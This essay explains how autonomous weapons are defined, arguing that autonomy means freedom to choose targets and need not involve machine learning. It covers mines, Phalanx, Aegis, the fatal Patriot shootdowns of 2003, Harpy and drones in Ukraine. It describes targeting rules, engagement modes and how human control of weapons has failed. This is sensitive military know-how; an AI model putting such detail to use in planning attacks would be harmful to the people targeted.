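# Why an autonomous weapon need not use artificial intelligence

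## What the correction says, and what "autonomous" and "AI" mean

A weapon can find and attack targets on its own by following simple rules that people wrote in advance, without the software that learns from data, which most people now call artificial intelligence (AI). The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, follows fixed rules and fires without further orders once a sailor switches on its automatic mode. A weapon that uses a lot of AI software can still require a person to choose its target.

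Paul Scharre calls the belief that intelligence makes a weapon autonomous "a common misperception". He served as a US Army Ranger and later led the Pentagon group that drafted the department's first policy on autonomy in weapons. His book *Army of None* (2018) explains at length why the belief is wrong.

The most common definition of an autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. Militaries say "engage" for attack, so the usual shorthand is "select and engage", which is also the wording in Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy. The definition concerns what the weapon does, not how its software works or how intelligent it is. "Weapon" here means the whole system of sensor, decision-making element and munition, so a missile that looks autonomous by itself may be part of a system in which a pilot picks the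 target.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the target or group of targets that a person has selected. Most guided weapons are semi-autonomous. A homing munition, meaning a missile, bomb or torpedo that steers itself, may be impossible to recall after launch, but a person chose what it should hit. The word "select" is somewhat ambiguous, since a homing missile's seeker also picks something out of its surroundings to steer towards. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) addresses this by defining an autonomous weapon as one that attacks targets "where a human has not decided those specific targets are to be engaged". Scharre and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, reserved the word "decision" for people to avoid arguments about machine minds and free will.

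### Three dimensions of autonomy

Scharre defines autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task on its own. *Army of None* divides it into three dimensions: the task, the person's relation to the machine during the task, and the machine's sophistication. These dimensions are independent, so a machine can be high on one and low on another.

The task a machine performs matters most. Scharre and Horowitz compare a toaster with a mine. Both use very simple mechanical switches and work without anyone intervening, but the mine kills people. On this view, calling a machine "autonomous" means nothing until someone names the task. A self-driving car, for example, steers and brakes by itself while the passenger picks the destination. Similarly, a weapon's software may find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer the missile while a person still chooses what to attack, which is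 the only task that counts for the definition.

The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a person's role in a machine's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a person in the loop, the machine does part of the job and then stops until the person acts. With a person on the loop, the machine runs the whole cycle by itself while the person watches and can stop it. A weapon that works this way is a supervised autonomous weapon. With the person out of the loop, the machine runs the whole cycle and nobody can step in, which Scharre calls fully autonomous operation. Scharre's example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which is supervised while its owner is home to intervene and fully autonomous when the owner goes out, even though its software stays the same.

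Thermostats show the range of sophistication. An old mechanical thermostat is *automatic* because it simply turns the heating on when the room gets too cold. A programmable digital thermostat is *automated*. It responds to the hour and the day as well as the temperature, but a user who knows the settings can still predict what it will do. People tend to call a "learning thermostat" like the Nest, which adjusts to a household's habits, *autonomous* because they know its goal but not how it will get there. Scharre set the family's Nest to 70 degrees Fahrenheit the night before they returned from a holiday, but they came home to a house at 84. The Nest had worked as programmed. Its hallway sensor had detected no movement, so a feature that Scharre had forgotten to turn off had put it back into energy-saving mode.

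The word "autonomous" is ambiguous. It can mean that a machine is at the top of the scale of sophistication, or only that it runs with no human in the loop. A mechanical thermostat in an empty house is merely automatic in the first sense but fully autonomous in the second. The same is true of much military hardware.

### Freedom, not intelligence

Scharre concludes that "it is freedom, not intelligence, that defines an autonomous weapon." Freedom here means how long, and over how wide an area, a weapon can search for something to attack. Scharre bases this conclusion on a comparison of two weapons that destroy enemy radars. The HARM, an American homing missile, flies for minutes, and whoever fires it has to know of a particular radar. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a flying weapon that can circle over an area and then dive on a target), flies for hours and can be launched without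 that knowledge. The extra freedom need not come from better software, since, as Scharre and Horowitz point out, a loitering munition's sensor and algorithm may be no more sophisticated than a homing missile's.

The idea predates the book. Scharre's working paper with Horowitz, from February 2015, already contains the three dimensions and distinguishes homing from loitering munitions by their freedom in time and space. That April, Scharre took the argument to Geneva, where states were discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. In the talk, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published as *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), Scharre told the delegates that an autonomous weapon "need not be very intelligent", comparing it to Deep Blue, the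 chess computer, which plays chess on its own but is not self-aware. A year later, a brief by Scharre and Sayler, which CNAS (2016) summarised on its website, described an autonomous weapon as free to select its own targets over a wide area according to parameters that people programmed beforehand.

The February paper also includes the converse point, that making a weapon smarter need not make it autonomous. A missile that uses automatic target recognition to make sure it hits only the ship a person chose is still semi-autonomous.

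Autonomy and intelligence are independent, but they are still related in practice. Scharre grants that simple recognition software has limited the usefulness of fully autonomous weapons, because militaries may not trust an unintelligent weapon with much freedom. He expects better machine intelligence to make autonomous targeting possible in more situations. Freedom also comes in degrees. A few hours of it is clearly more than a few minutes, but the definition gives no point at which a homing missile becomes a weapon that searches for its own targets. In an interview with the political scientist Frank Sauer, published as *What degree of human involvement should there be in the use of force?* (2021), Scharre admitted that the line between human and machine decisions seems clear in principle but gets blurry in the details of actual weapons.

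### Roff's narrower word

Heather Roff, who was then studying autonomous weapons at Arizona State University and Oxford, at first took almost the same view. Roff (2015), in *Autonomous weapons*, described them as able to "detect, select, and fire on targets without human intervention", and insisted that the issue was the choice of target, not precision. Seven weeks later, Roff (2016), in *Distinguishing autonomous from automatic weapons*, used a different boundary for what counts as autonomous.

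The problem was the verb "select". Roff holds that a weapon that scans an area for a certain radar signature or a certain face selects nothing, because a person already selected the target by programming in its description or marking out the area. Roff calls such a weapon automatic. If "select" instead means only sensing a target, then cruise missiles, torpedoes and sea mines would all be autonomous, and Roff thinks it highly unlikely that any state would describe them that way.

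Roff reserved "autonomous" for what the essay calls limited learning weapons, which can learn and can change their sub-goals while in use. Such a weapon would work out how best to pursue a military objective, as soldiers do when they "take a hill". Roff wanted states to ban these weapons outright. Roff thought sophisticated automatic weapons needed rules on use, and that they too could, in the essay's words, wreak havoc on civilian populations.

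This does not contradict Scharre's account of how existing weapons work. People program radar signatures into a weapon like the Harpy and launch it into an area, where it destroys a radar that nobody had singled out. Scharre calls such a weapon autonomous because a person who specifies a class of targets has not yet chosen a target, whereas Roff in 2016 counts specifying the class as choosing the target and so calls the weapon automatic. No test flight could settle this, because they disagree about what the word "autonomous" should cover. Both want to avoid a definition so wide that it includes every homing missile since the Second World War. To exclude those missiles, Scharre considers what the person knew at launch, while Roff considers what the weapon can learn afterwards.

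Scharre has an argument against Roff's kind of answer. In the interview with Sauer, he called it "largely a fruitless exercise" to define autonomous weapons by the intelligence of the machine, because of how people use the word. They call machines "autonomous" when the machines do not exist yet or seem a bit mysterious. Once somebody builds the machine and they see how it works, they decide that it is only automated, because it is just following its program. But all of these machines follow their programs, so on this definition the threshold for "autonomous" would move every time the technology advanced. Scharre's own work illustrates how the label can shift. The 2015 paper lists self-driving cars among "automated" systems, and *Army of None* uses a self-driving car to explain what "autonomous" means.

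This is a good argument against a standard like "intelligent" or "sophisticated". It works less well against Roff's, because whether a weapon's software keeps changing after deployment is a definite property that its engineers would know. The weakness of Roff's standard is that no weapon in service in 2016 met it. By Roff's own account, militaries that could put limited learning algorithms into weapons had not deployed them.

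### Whether Roff's view changed

Roff's later work moved away from the 2016 line, gradually at first. The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for better data on the weapons that states already use, and Roff built a database from public information on systems from the largest manufacturers in the United States, Russia, China, France and Germany. The reported total changed over time. Roff spoke of "about 250" systems in an interview with Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, which funded some of Roff's research. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) gives 284, and the slides *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control* (Roff and Moyes, 2017) give 256.

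Roff coded each system on about 20 variables, most of them yes-or-no, such as whether it navigates, homes, identifies targets or ranks them. Learning is only one of these variables. Roff then combined the main variables into three indices, each a weighted sum with a maximum of 1.0. Self-mobility covers movement, navigation and homing. Self-direction covers the identification and ranking of targets. Self-determination covers the decision to engage, communication, planning, changes of goal and learning. Conn reports that most "smart" weapons scored high on mobility and direction, but few if any had self-determining capabilities. That fits the 2016 essay's claim that nobody had fielded a weapon that learns.

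The database fits less well with the essay's sharp distinction between two kinds of weapon. In the interview, published as *Experts Weigh In On Autonomous Weapons*, Roff said that autonomy "isn't just binary", which is much closer to Scharre's dimensions. Roff also dismissed the phrase "in the loop" as an unhelpful heuristic, arguing that people will always be the ones who decide to use a weapon. Roff preferred to ask how large the task is and how much time, space and distance separate the person's decision from the use of force, which is almost the same as what Scharre's "freedom" measures.

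In their slides *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and the philosopher David Danks concentrate on machines that respond to changes in context and plan beyond their immediate goal. They note that autonomy in planning is not the same as autonomy in learning.

By 2019 Roff had stopped using "autonomous" in the narrow sense. Roff (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that autonomous systems "may or may not be lifelong learners", and that even the broadest definitions of autonomy do not seem to require such learning. That October, on a podcast with Alex Woodson of the Carnegie Council, published as *Making AI Work Ethically Responsibly* (2019), Roff said that "we already have autonomous weapons systems, to be frank", and named the Harpy and its successor, the Harop. Roff still worried most about weapons that go on learning in the field, where they may pick up behaviour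 that nobody has tested. As one remedy, Roff suggested letting a system learn first and then freezing it before deployment.

### Two senses of "AI"

Roff also said on the same podcast that there can be no autonomous systems without AI on them. This does not contradict the correction, because Roff was using "AI" to mean any set of computational techniques that pursues a goal, which can include hand-written rules.

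Roff's essay uses tax software to explain the two senses of "AI". When a user clicks "married", the program applies the rules that programmers wrote for married people. It does not understand what marriage is, and a human has to rewrite the rules when the tax code changes. The philosopher John Haugeland named such programs "good old-fashioned AI". In machine learning, people supply example data and an algorithm generates its own rules from it. Roff thinks that if hand-written rules count as AI, someone has to explain why AI is suddenly something to fear, and that if they don't, much of the automation people worry about has nothing to do with AI.

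Horowitz has applied the broad sense to weapons. In March 2026 Horowitz, who had overseen the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, gave an interview to Jordan Schneider, published as *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, Horowitz said, often with "essentially deterministic, good old-fashioned AI", and the example was the Phalanx. On that usage the Phalanx does use AI, and anyone who offers it as an autonomous weapon without AI is wrong. The correction holds strictly only if AI means machine learning. Horowitz has leaned on the narrow sense as well: Horowitz (2016) wrote that simple autonomous weapons were "already possible" while there was "vast uncertainty" about what AI could do for militaries, a contrast that makes little sense if the simple weapons were running on AI themselves. (A pressure mine has no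 software at all and so escapes the problem, but analysts disagree about whether a mine is an autonomous weapon.)

The word "deterministic" does not separate the two senses. Horowitz also uses it for a weapon that has only recently become feasible, a loitering munition with an image classifier trained on, say, pictures of Russian tanks. The munition flies to an area and checks images until the classifier labels one as a tank, then attacks. Once training has stopped, the classifier gives the same answer to the same picture every time, as a hand-written rule would, although its rule comes from training.

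The tank hunter also shows how far Roff's 2016 test was from a test for machine learning. People used machine learning to build the weapon, but it does not keep learning in flight or change its sub-goals, so it would count as automatic under that test.

Whether a weapon chooses its own targets and whether its software came from machine learning are separate questions, and each combination of answers has an example:

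| | Fixed rules | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Harpy | Loitering munition with a trained tank classifier |
| Semi-autonomous | HARM | Ukrainian drone with last-kilometre guidance |

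## Mines, Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot: weapons that fire by fixed rules

Mines, the Phalanx gun, the Aegis system on American warships and the Patriot missile battery can all attack without a person approving each target. All four follow fixed rules, but they differ in who writes the rules and how much people can intervene once the weapon is active.

### Mines

A mine has about the simplest rule a weapon can have. It explodes when something comes near and pushes a sensor reading past a threshold. Some naval and antitank mines also have a counter, which lets the first few ships or vehicles pass so that the mine destroys one further back in the convoy. Whoever laid the mine takes no part in the attack and can prevent it only by clearing the mine.

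Mines sound like autonomous weapons, but Scharre treats them as a borderline case because they do not search for targets. A mine stays where someone put it, apart from some naval mines that drift with the current, so it has almost no freedom in space. But it has more freedom in time than any other weapon, since it can stay live for years after a war unless its designers made it deactivate itself. Scharre cites an estimate of more than 110 million landmines in 68 countries by the mid-1990s. Landmines have killed thousands of civilians, many of them children, partly because the threshold that sets them off is a very crude rule that treats a child's step like a soldier's. The 1997 Ottawa Treaty, which 162 nations have adopted, bans antipersonnel mines but permits antitank and naval ones.

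The American Mk 60 CAPTOR was much more like an autonomous weapon than an ordinary mine is, yet it needed little intelligence. It was moored to the seabed like other naval mines, but instead of exploding it released a torpedo that homed in on the target. A ship has to pass over an ordinary mine to set it off, whereas the CAPTOR had a published range of 8,000 yards (about 7.3 kilometres). In principle, one CAPTOR could attack ships across nearly 170 square kilometres of sea. The US Navy kept it in service through the 1980s and 1990s and then retired it. When Scharre wrote in 2018, the only mine of this type still in service was the PMK-2, a Russian design that Russia and China use.

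### Phalanx

The Phalanx is a 20-millimetre Gatling gun with search and tracking radars mounted on top. The US Navy first installed it in 1980, on the aircraft carrier *Coral Sea*. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives its range as 300 metres to 5 kilometres, and rates it as not very effective near either limit. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers 5 kilometres in about 16 seconds. A sailor who had to study and approve each target would use up much of that time.

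The US Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* lists the steps that the gun performs by itself, from search to cease-fire. In automatic mode they run roughly as follows:

1. The search radar detects an object.
2. The computer evaluates whether the object is a threat. According to a Navy training text, *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, the gun engages anti-ship missiles and high-speed, low-level aircraft that have got past the ship's other defences.
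3. The tracking radar locks on to the target, and the gun fires.
4. The radar follows both the target and the gun's own bullets, and the computer keeps correcting the aim to bring the two together.
5. The computer assesses whether the gun has destroyed the target and stops firing.

The most important rule is in the second step. Scharre explains that the rules in such defences may vary with a threat's direction, angle and speed. The US Navy's public fact file on the gun, *MK 15* (2021), gives no numerical thresholds.

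A person can still choose the Phalanx's mode. In manual mode the computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, but the operator has to fire the gun. In automatic mode the operator can override the computer to disengage a target. The operator has to decide quickly, because at 4,500 rounds a minute the gun would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds.

On 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer *Yuugiri* shot down an American A-6E Intruder that was towing a gunnery target during RIMPAC, a large naval exercise in the Pacific, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. Both aviators ejected, and the *Yuugiri* rescued them. The next day, The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) quoted a Japanese navy official who suspected a mechanical problem. But the Japanese investigation found that the gunnery officer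 had given the order to fire before anyone contacted the plane to confirm its position, and that the captain had failed to notice the mistake, as The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that October. The gun's automation did not protect the plane from the early order.

Engineers have upgraded the Phalanx several times since 1980, but the published upgrades do not include machine learning. The current version, Block 1B, has an electro-optical sensor for use against small boats, helicopters and drones. According to *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer, RTX, its control stations let operators identify a target by sight before engaging it, which gives people more of a role than before. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for a Navy research centre, describes a land version that shoots down rockets and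 mortar rounds, a version that launches missiles, and lasers that use the Phalanx mounting. These accounts do not prove that the gun has no machine learning, since navies do not publish the code that controls their guns.

### Aegis

Aegis connects a warship's radar to its weapons against aircraft, ships and submarines. The US Navy first fielded it in 1983 and had it on more than eighty ships by 2018. A computer called Command and Decision runs the radar and weapons according to what the Navy calls "doctrine" statements, which are essentially small programs for responding to particular kinds of threat. The ship's officers and senior enlisted specialists start drafting them months before a deployment, and the captain approves them. A destroyer bound for the western Pacific may carry different doctrine from one bound for the Persian Gulf, because Chinese and Iranian missiles pose different threats.

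Aegis has four settings for firing at a track, meaning an object the radar has detected. In manual, sailors carry out the engagement themselves. In Semi-Auto, the computer works out part of the firing solution and a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the work but still requires a person to act before anything launches. Auto-Special is the only setting in which the computer fires by itself at whatever meets the parameters, while the crew watches and can intervene. The captain can mix these settings, for example by using Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which may give less warning. The same ship can therefore be a semi-autonomous weapon against one threat and a supervised autonomous weapon against another.

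Under any doctrine, the weapons can fire only if someone has inserted and turned the key to the Fire Inhibit Switch, which otherwise cuts their power. When a ship arrives in a region, the crew runs its doctrine with the weapons' power cut to see whether anything in the normal surroundings would have triggered a launch. Only the captain can activate doctrine or delegate that authority, in writing, to the tactical action officer on watch.

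Scharre watched a crew demonstrate all four settings in a simulator at the Navy's Aegis training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia. The manual shot took less than a minute, and Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half. In Auto-Special, the missiles launched within "a handful of heartbeats". But the tactical action officer turned the key only when the simulated threat appeared, and turned it back as soon as the missile had launched. In a last run, the crew let the computer fire a missile and then destroyed that missile in flight.

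Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the centre, told Scharre that a ship could sail for months with no doctrine active. Galluch wanted Auto-Special for attacks by many missiles at once, because a watch of ten or twelve people, busy with helicopters and small boats, can miss some of the missiles.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's land-based defence against missiles and aircraft, also had a manual and an automatic mode, and crews could set them separately for each type of threat. But designers and testers had written the rules years earlier, and the soldiers at the consoles chose among a handful of modes. Scharre sees this as the main contrast with Aegis, whose doctrine reflects what each ship's captain wants.

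In March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet coming in to land, killing its crew, Kevin Main and Dave Williams. The computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and also descends towards its target. The Tornado should have been broadcasting a signal that identified it as friendly, but its transmitter was off or broken. The battery could not have read the signal anyway, because nobody had loaded the codes. Its outdated equipment also could not connect to other units' radars. The officer in charge, a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training, asked the other units by radio whether they saw a missile. None did, but they might not have been in a position to see one. With seconds to decide, the crew fired. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could confuse aircraft with anti-radiation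 missiles, but the Army had neither corrected the fault nor included it in the operators' training.

The Army then ordered crews to use manual mode against anti-radiation missiles and to keep their launchers on standby. On 2 April, another battery's screen falsely showed an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of interference from a nearby Patriot radar. The commander ordered the launchers from standby to "operate". Because the battery was still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, two interceptors launched immediately. They hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The jet had been broadcasting its friendly signal, and the Patriot's radar had correctly shown it as an aircraft.

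In Scharre's terms, Patriot was semi-autonomous when it hit the Tornado and autonomous when it hit the F/A-18. A person in the loop did not prevent the Tornado shootdown, because the lieutenant had little information beyond the computer's label. Patriot followed its rules in both cases and did not break down, but its operators did not know enough about where those rules would fail.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that its operators "were trained to trust the system's software". That would make sense under heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The board called the missile defence a substantial success, judging that eight of the nine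 interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did, but it recommended giving operators more control.

That was hard to achieve. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the Army's three-year review after the shootdowns. In a 2017 CNAS paper, he described Patriot's semi-automatic mode as only slightly more automated than the system it replaced, and its automatic mode as a significant jump. He also told Scharre that Patriot crews trained in a "sham environment" much less demanding than combat. In 2010 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reported that Patriot's complexity had exceeded its operators' capabilities and training.

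Aegis crews practise with their system every day at sea, which Hawley thought protected them from this kind of self-deception. Even so, in 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The captain gave the order during a gun battle with Iranian boats, after the crew had mistaken the airliner for a fighter that took off from the same airport. More automation might have helped in this case, because the airliner was flying a commercial route and broadcasting its identity, and Scharre argues that an Aegis system following well-written doctrine would not have fired at it.

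Scharre wrote in 2018 that nothing similar had happened since. But Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports that on 21 December 2024 the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* says that the Navy attributed the shootdown to misidentification under pressure and to degraded data links and identification equipment. By one account of the investigation, the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. Careful procedures help, but they depend on the crew having a reasonably accurate picture of what is in the sky.

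Scharre thinks a more advanced Patriot might not have fired on the ambiguous tracks that led to the Patriot deaths. But he also thinks that each added rule makes a system harder for its crew to predict, and that software that learns is harder still to test. Outsiders cannot easily establish whether Aegis or Patriot has since gained any machine learning. The Navy would not even let Scharre record the exact commands sailors used in the simulator. Both systems were firing automatically by hand-written rules long before the current wave of AI.

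### Has air defence already weakened human control?

Automated defences are common. Scharre counted at least thirty nations in 2018 that used supervised autonomous weapons to defend ships, vehicles or bases. In the 2026 interview with Schneider, Horowitz said about forty militaries had deployed autonomous weapons. Both figures are approximate and Horowitz's category is wider, so the difference between them is not a count of new users. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's figure of 89 militaries covers air-defence systems generally.

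In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts cite that last figure and argue that this long experience has done damage. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems and studied accidents involving four. They conclude that human control has become "meaningless" in two ways. The systems are often too fast and complex for operators to deliberate. And as militaries have automated one task after another, operators have gone from actively controlling the weapon to passively supervising it, so "control" has come to mean less. Nobody announced this as a policy, but Bode and Watts think that militaries came to accept it through practice, and that it now undercuts the effort in Geneva to write a stronger standard into law.

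They set three conditions for meaningful control. Operators need to understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the system's output instead of over-trusting it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado met none of these conditions, even though a person approved the shot. The conditions apply whether engineers wrote the software's rules by hand or the software learned them from data, since a crew can be equally ignorant of either.

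The argument is convincing about Patriot in 2003, but less so about air defence in general. Bode and Watts chose their four detailed cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can show how human control fails but not how often. In one of the four, Flight 655, the captain made the decision, and more automation might have saved the passengers. Aegis crews can also write their own rules, test them with the weapons off and keep a hand on the key, although *Gettysburg* shows that this is not always enough.

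If a ship has seconds to stop several missiles, a crew that deliberates over each one may lose the ship. Horowitz defends existing automated and guided weapons because they are more accurate than earlier weapons and because American policy and law still hold a person responsible for using them. But being responsible for a weapon doesn't guarantee control over it. The lieutenant in Kuwait was responsible for the decision to fire, and the Army's investigation cleared her because she had made the best call she could with the information she had.

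## From Harpy to the drones of Ukraine: weapons that search for targets

Ship and base defences engage targets that approach them. Other weapons fly out to search an area where a commander only suspects there are targets, which gives them far more of what Scharre calls freedom. Militaries built such weapons decades before machine learning could identify a tank in a photograph.

### The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile

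From 1982 to 1994 the US Navy had a missile that could hunt for Soviet ships by itself, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM). The plan was for a ship or submarine to fire it over the horizon, towards a place where Soviet ships might be. The missile would cruise there, fly a search pattern looking for a ship's radar signature, and attack if it found one. Scharre calls it the first operational fully autonomous weapon, although nobody recognised this at the time.

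The Navy never fired TASM in combat. Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on it in the 1980s, told Scharre why. The missile could fly further than the ship's own sensors could see, so a helicopter or patrol aircraft had to find the target first. The target could then move while the missile was in flight, and the area where the target might be kept growing. TASM's search pattern partly made up for this, but the missile could not reliably tell an enemy warship from a merchant ship, so a wider search raised the risk of hitting the wrong one. Commanders might have accepted that risk in an all-out war with the Soviet Navy, but they were unlikely to get approval in anything less. McGrath called TASM "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". He also didn't want to waste an expensive missile on an area that might be empty. He told Scharre that the feature he would most like in a future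 weapon was a datalink rather than autonomy.

The Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which the Pentagon developed later to restore the Navy's ability to strike ships at long range, has much more sophisticated software but less freedom to choose its target. In a video simulation by its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, a sailor chooses an enemy cruiser before launch. The missile loses contact with its controllers, steers around unexpected threats, and picks out the cruiser from five objects. On that evidence, LRASM is semi-autonomous, but Lockheed's website had called it "autonomous" three times. The company presumably did not change the missile, but after a critical *New York Times* article in November 2014 it changed the word to "semiautonomous" in several places, and later dropped both words.

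### Harpy and HARM

The Harpy has been in use since the early 1990s. Israel has sold it to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey, and China has reportedly copied it. It attacks radars, which are easier to find than tanks because they broadcast signals, so a fairly simple rule for matching those signals is enough. The HARM attacks radars too. Scharre's figures for the two weapons are:

| | HARM | Harpy | Harpy compared with HARM |
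|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the air | About 4.5 minutes | 2.5 hours | About 33 times as long |
| Distance | 90 km | 500 km | About 5.6 times as far |
| What picks the radar | The person who fires it | The weapon | |

The HARM's 4.5 minutes is the time it takes to fly 90 kilometres at its top speed of about 1,200 kilometres an hour. The Harpy is much slower, so its advantage in time is much larger than its advantage in distance. Time matters a great deal against radars because these weapons can't home in on a radar that is switched off. A Harpy can circle until somebody switches the radar on, but a HARM can't, so firing one without a particular radar in mind would usually waste it.

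The Sensor Fuzed Weapon, an American antitank bomb, falls between these two. It scatters forty small discs called skeets over several acres. Each skeet searches for a vehicle below it with laser and infrared sensors and fires a metal slug into whatever it finds. As with the Harpy, nobody chooses the individual targets, but each skeet can search for only a few seconds, and the pilot has to know that a group of tanks is there. Scharre therefore compares the bomb to a salvo of forty homing munitions fired at one cluster of targets, though he admits that it "defies categorization".

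By 2018, the technology for simple weapons like TASM and Harpy had existed for decades, yet Scharre could find only one fully autonomous loitering munition in use, the Harpy. Its successor, the Harop, has a communications link that lets an operator pick the target. Scharre thought commanders would hesitate to launch costly single-use weapons at places that might contain no targets.

The war in Ukraine has weakened that reason for restraint, because both armies use cheap drones in large numbers. Jamming there has also made McGrath's datalink less dependable, because it can cut a drone's connection to its pilot. A drone that can finish its attack without that connection is therefore valuable, even if a person has already chosen its target.

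### Machine vision with a person choosing the target

In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopter drones. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators selected the final target groups by hand on their screens. The drones could use AI to adjust their flight path after losing the radio signal, and to identify and rank targets with onboard computer vision. If they ranked targets only within the groups that operators had selected, they were semi-autonomous, regardless of how good their computer vision was.

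Until the summer of 2026, machine vision was used at scale only in the last stage of an attack, to lock on to a target an operator had already chosen, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation.

Some drones could operate more autonomously than their users allow. The Altius, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks with other drones. Just Security notes that Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". But in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said that the operator must still decide whether to attack each target. A commander could make such a drone autonomous by changing the procedure for using it, without improving its software. Other AI tools only help staff detect, identify or rank possible targets, and a person decides whether to attack.

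### Reports of drones that choose with AI

Several reports describe weapons that combine machine vision with the freedom to choose. The evidence for them varies.

The earliest well-known case is the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that government forces used in Libya's civil war. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described drones that attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the Kargu-2 had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. The missing connection does not prove full autonomy, because a homing missile also flies without one after a person has picked the target, as does LRASM in Lockheed's video.

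The claim about Russia's V2U drone is more specific, but it comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that Ukraine's Defence Intelligence said in June 2025 that the V2U's key feature was its ability "to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". A Ukrainian corps that shot one down put its weight at 3.5 kilograms and its flight time at up to an hour, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s forces shoot down Russia’s new AI-powered drone in Donetsk region*. That is less than half the Harpy's flight time but over ten times HARM's. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* describes it searching up to 60 kilometres behind the front for vehicles that match images loaded beforehand. Investigators can learn from a captured drone what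 hardware it carries and perhaps what its software can do, but it is harder to learn from the wreckage whether the drone chose its own target on a particular flight.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, described the third case to *New Scientist* at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. In mid-2024, he said, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters in "Terminator mode" to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The drones had no connection to an operator and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Piloted drones later flew over the area, and those who reviewed the footage concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

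Kokhanovskyy is in a position to know, but he also makes drones for a living. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Official Ukrainian policy forbids attacks of this kind. The drones sent back no video, so the evidence for what they did comes from the later flights.

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage of this and other Molniyas found cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars each, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted. It held images of the terrain and code that, Ukrainian officials said, showed what kinds of object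 the drone had been trained to attack. *New York Times* reporters saw and photographed two other drones, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians does not appear in their article.

The missing antenna shows only that nobody was steering the drone. The terrain images show little more, since a drone can use them to navigate. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, points out that Tomahawk cruise missiles already navigated by matching images in the 1980s. The code is much better evidence that the drone had some part in choosing its targets, because it lists things to recognise and attack.

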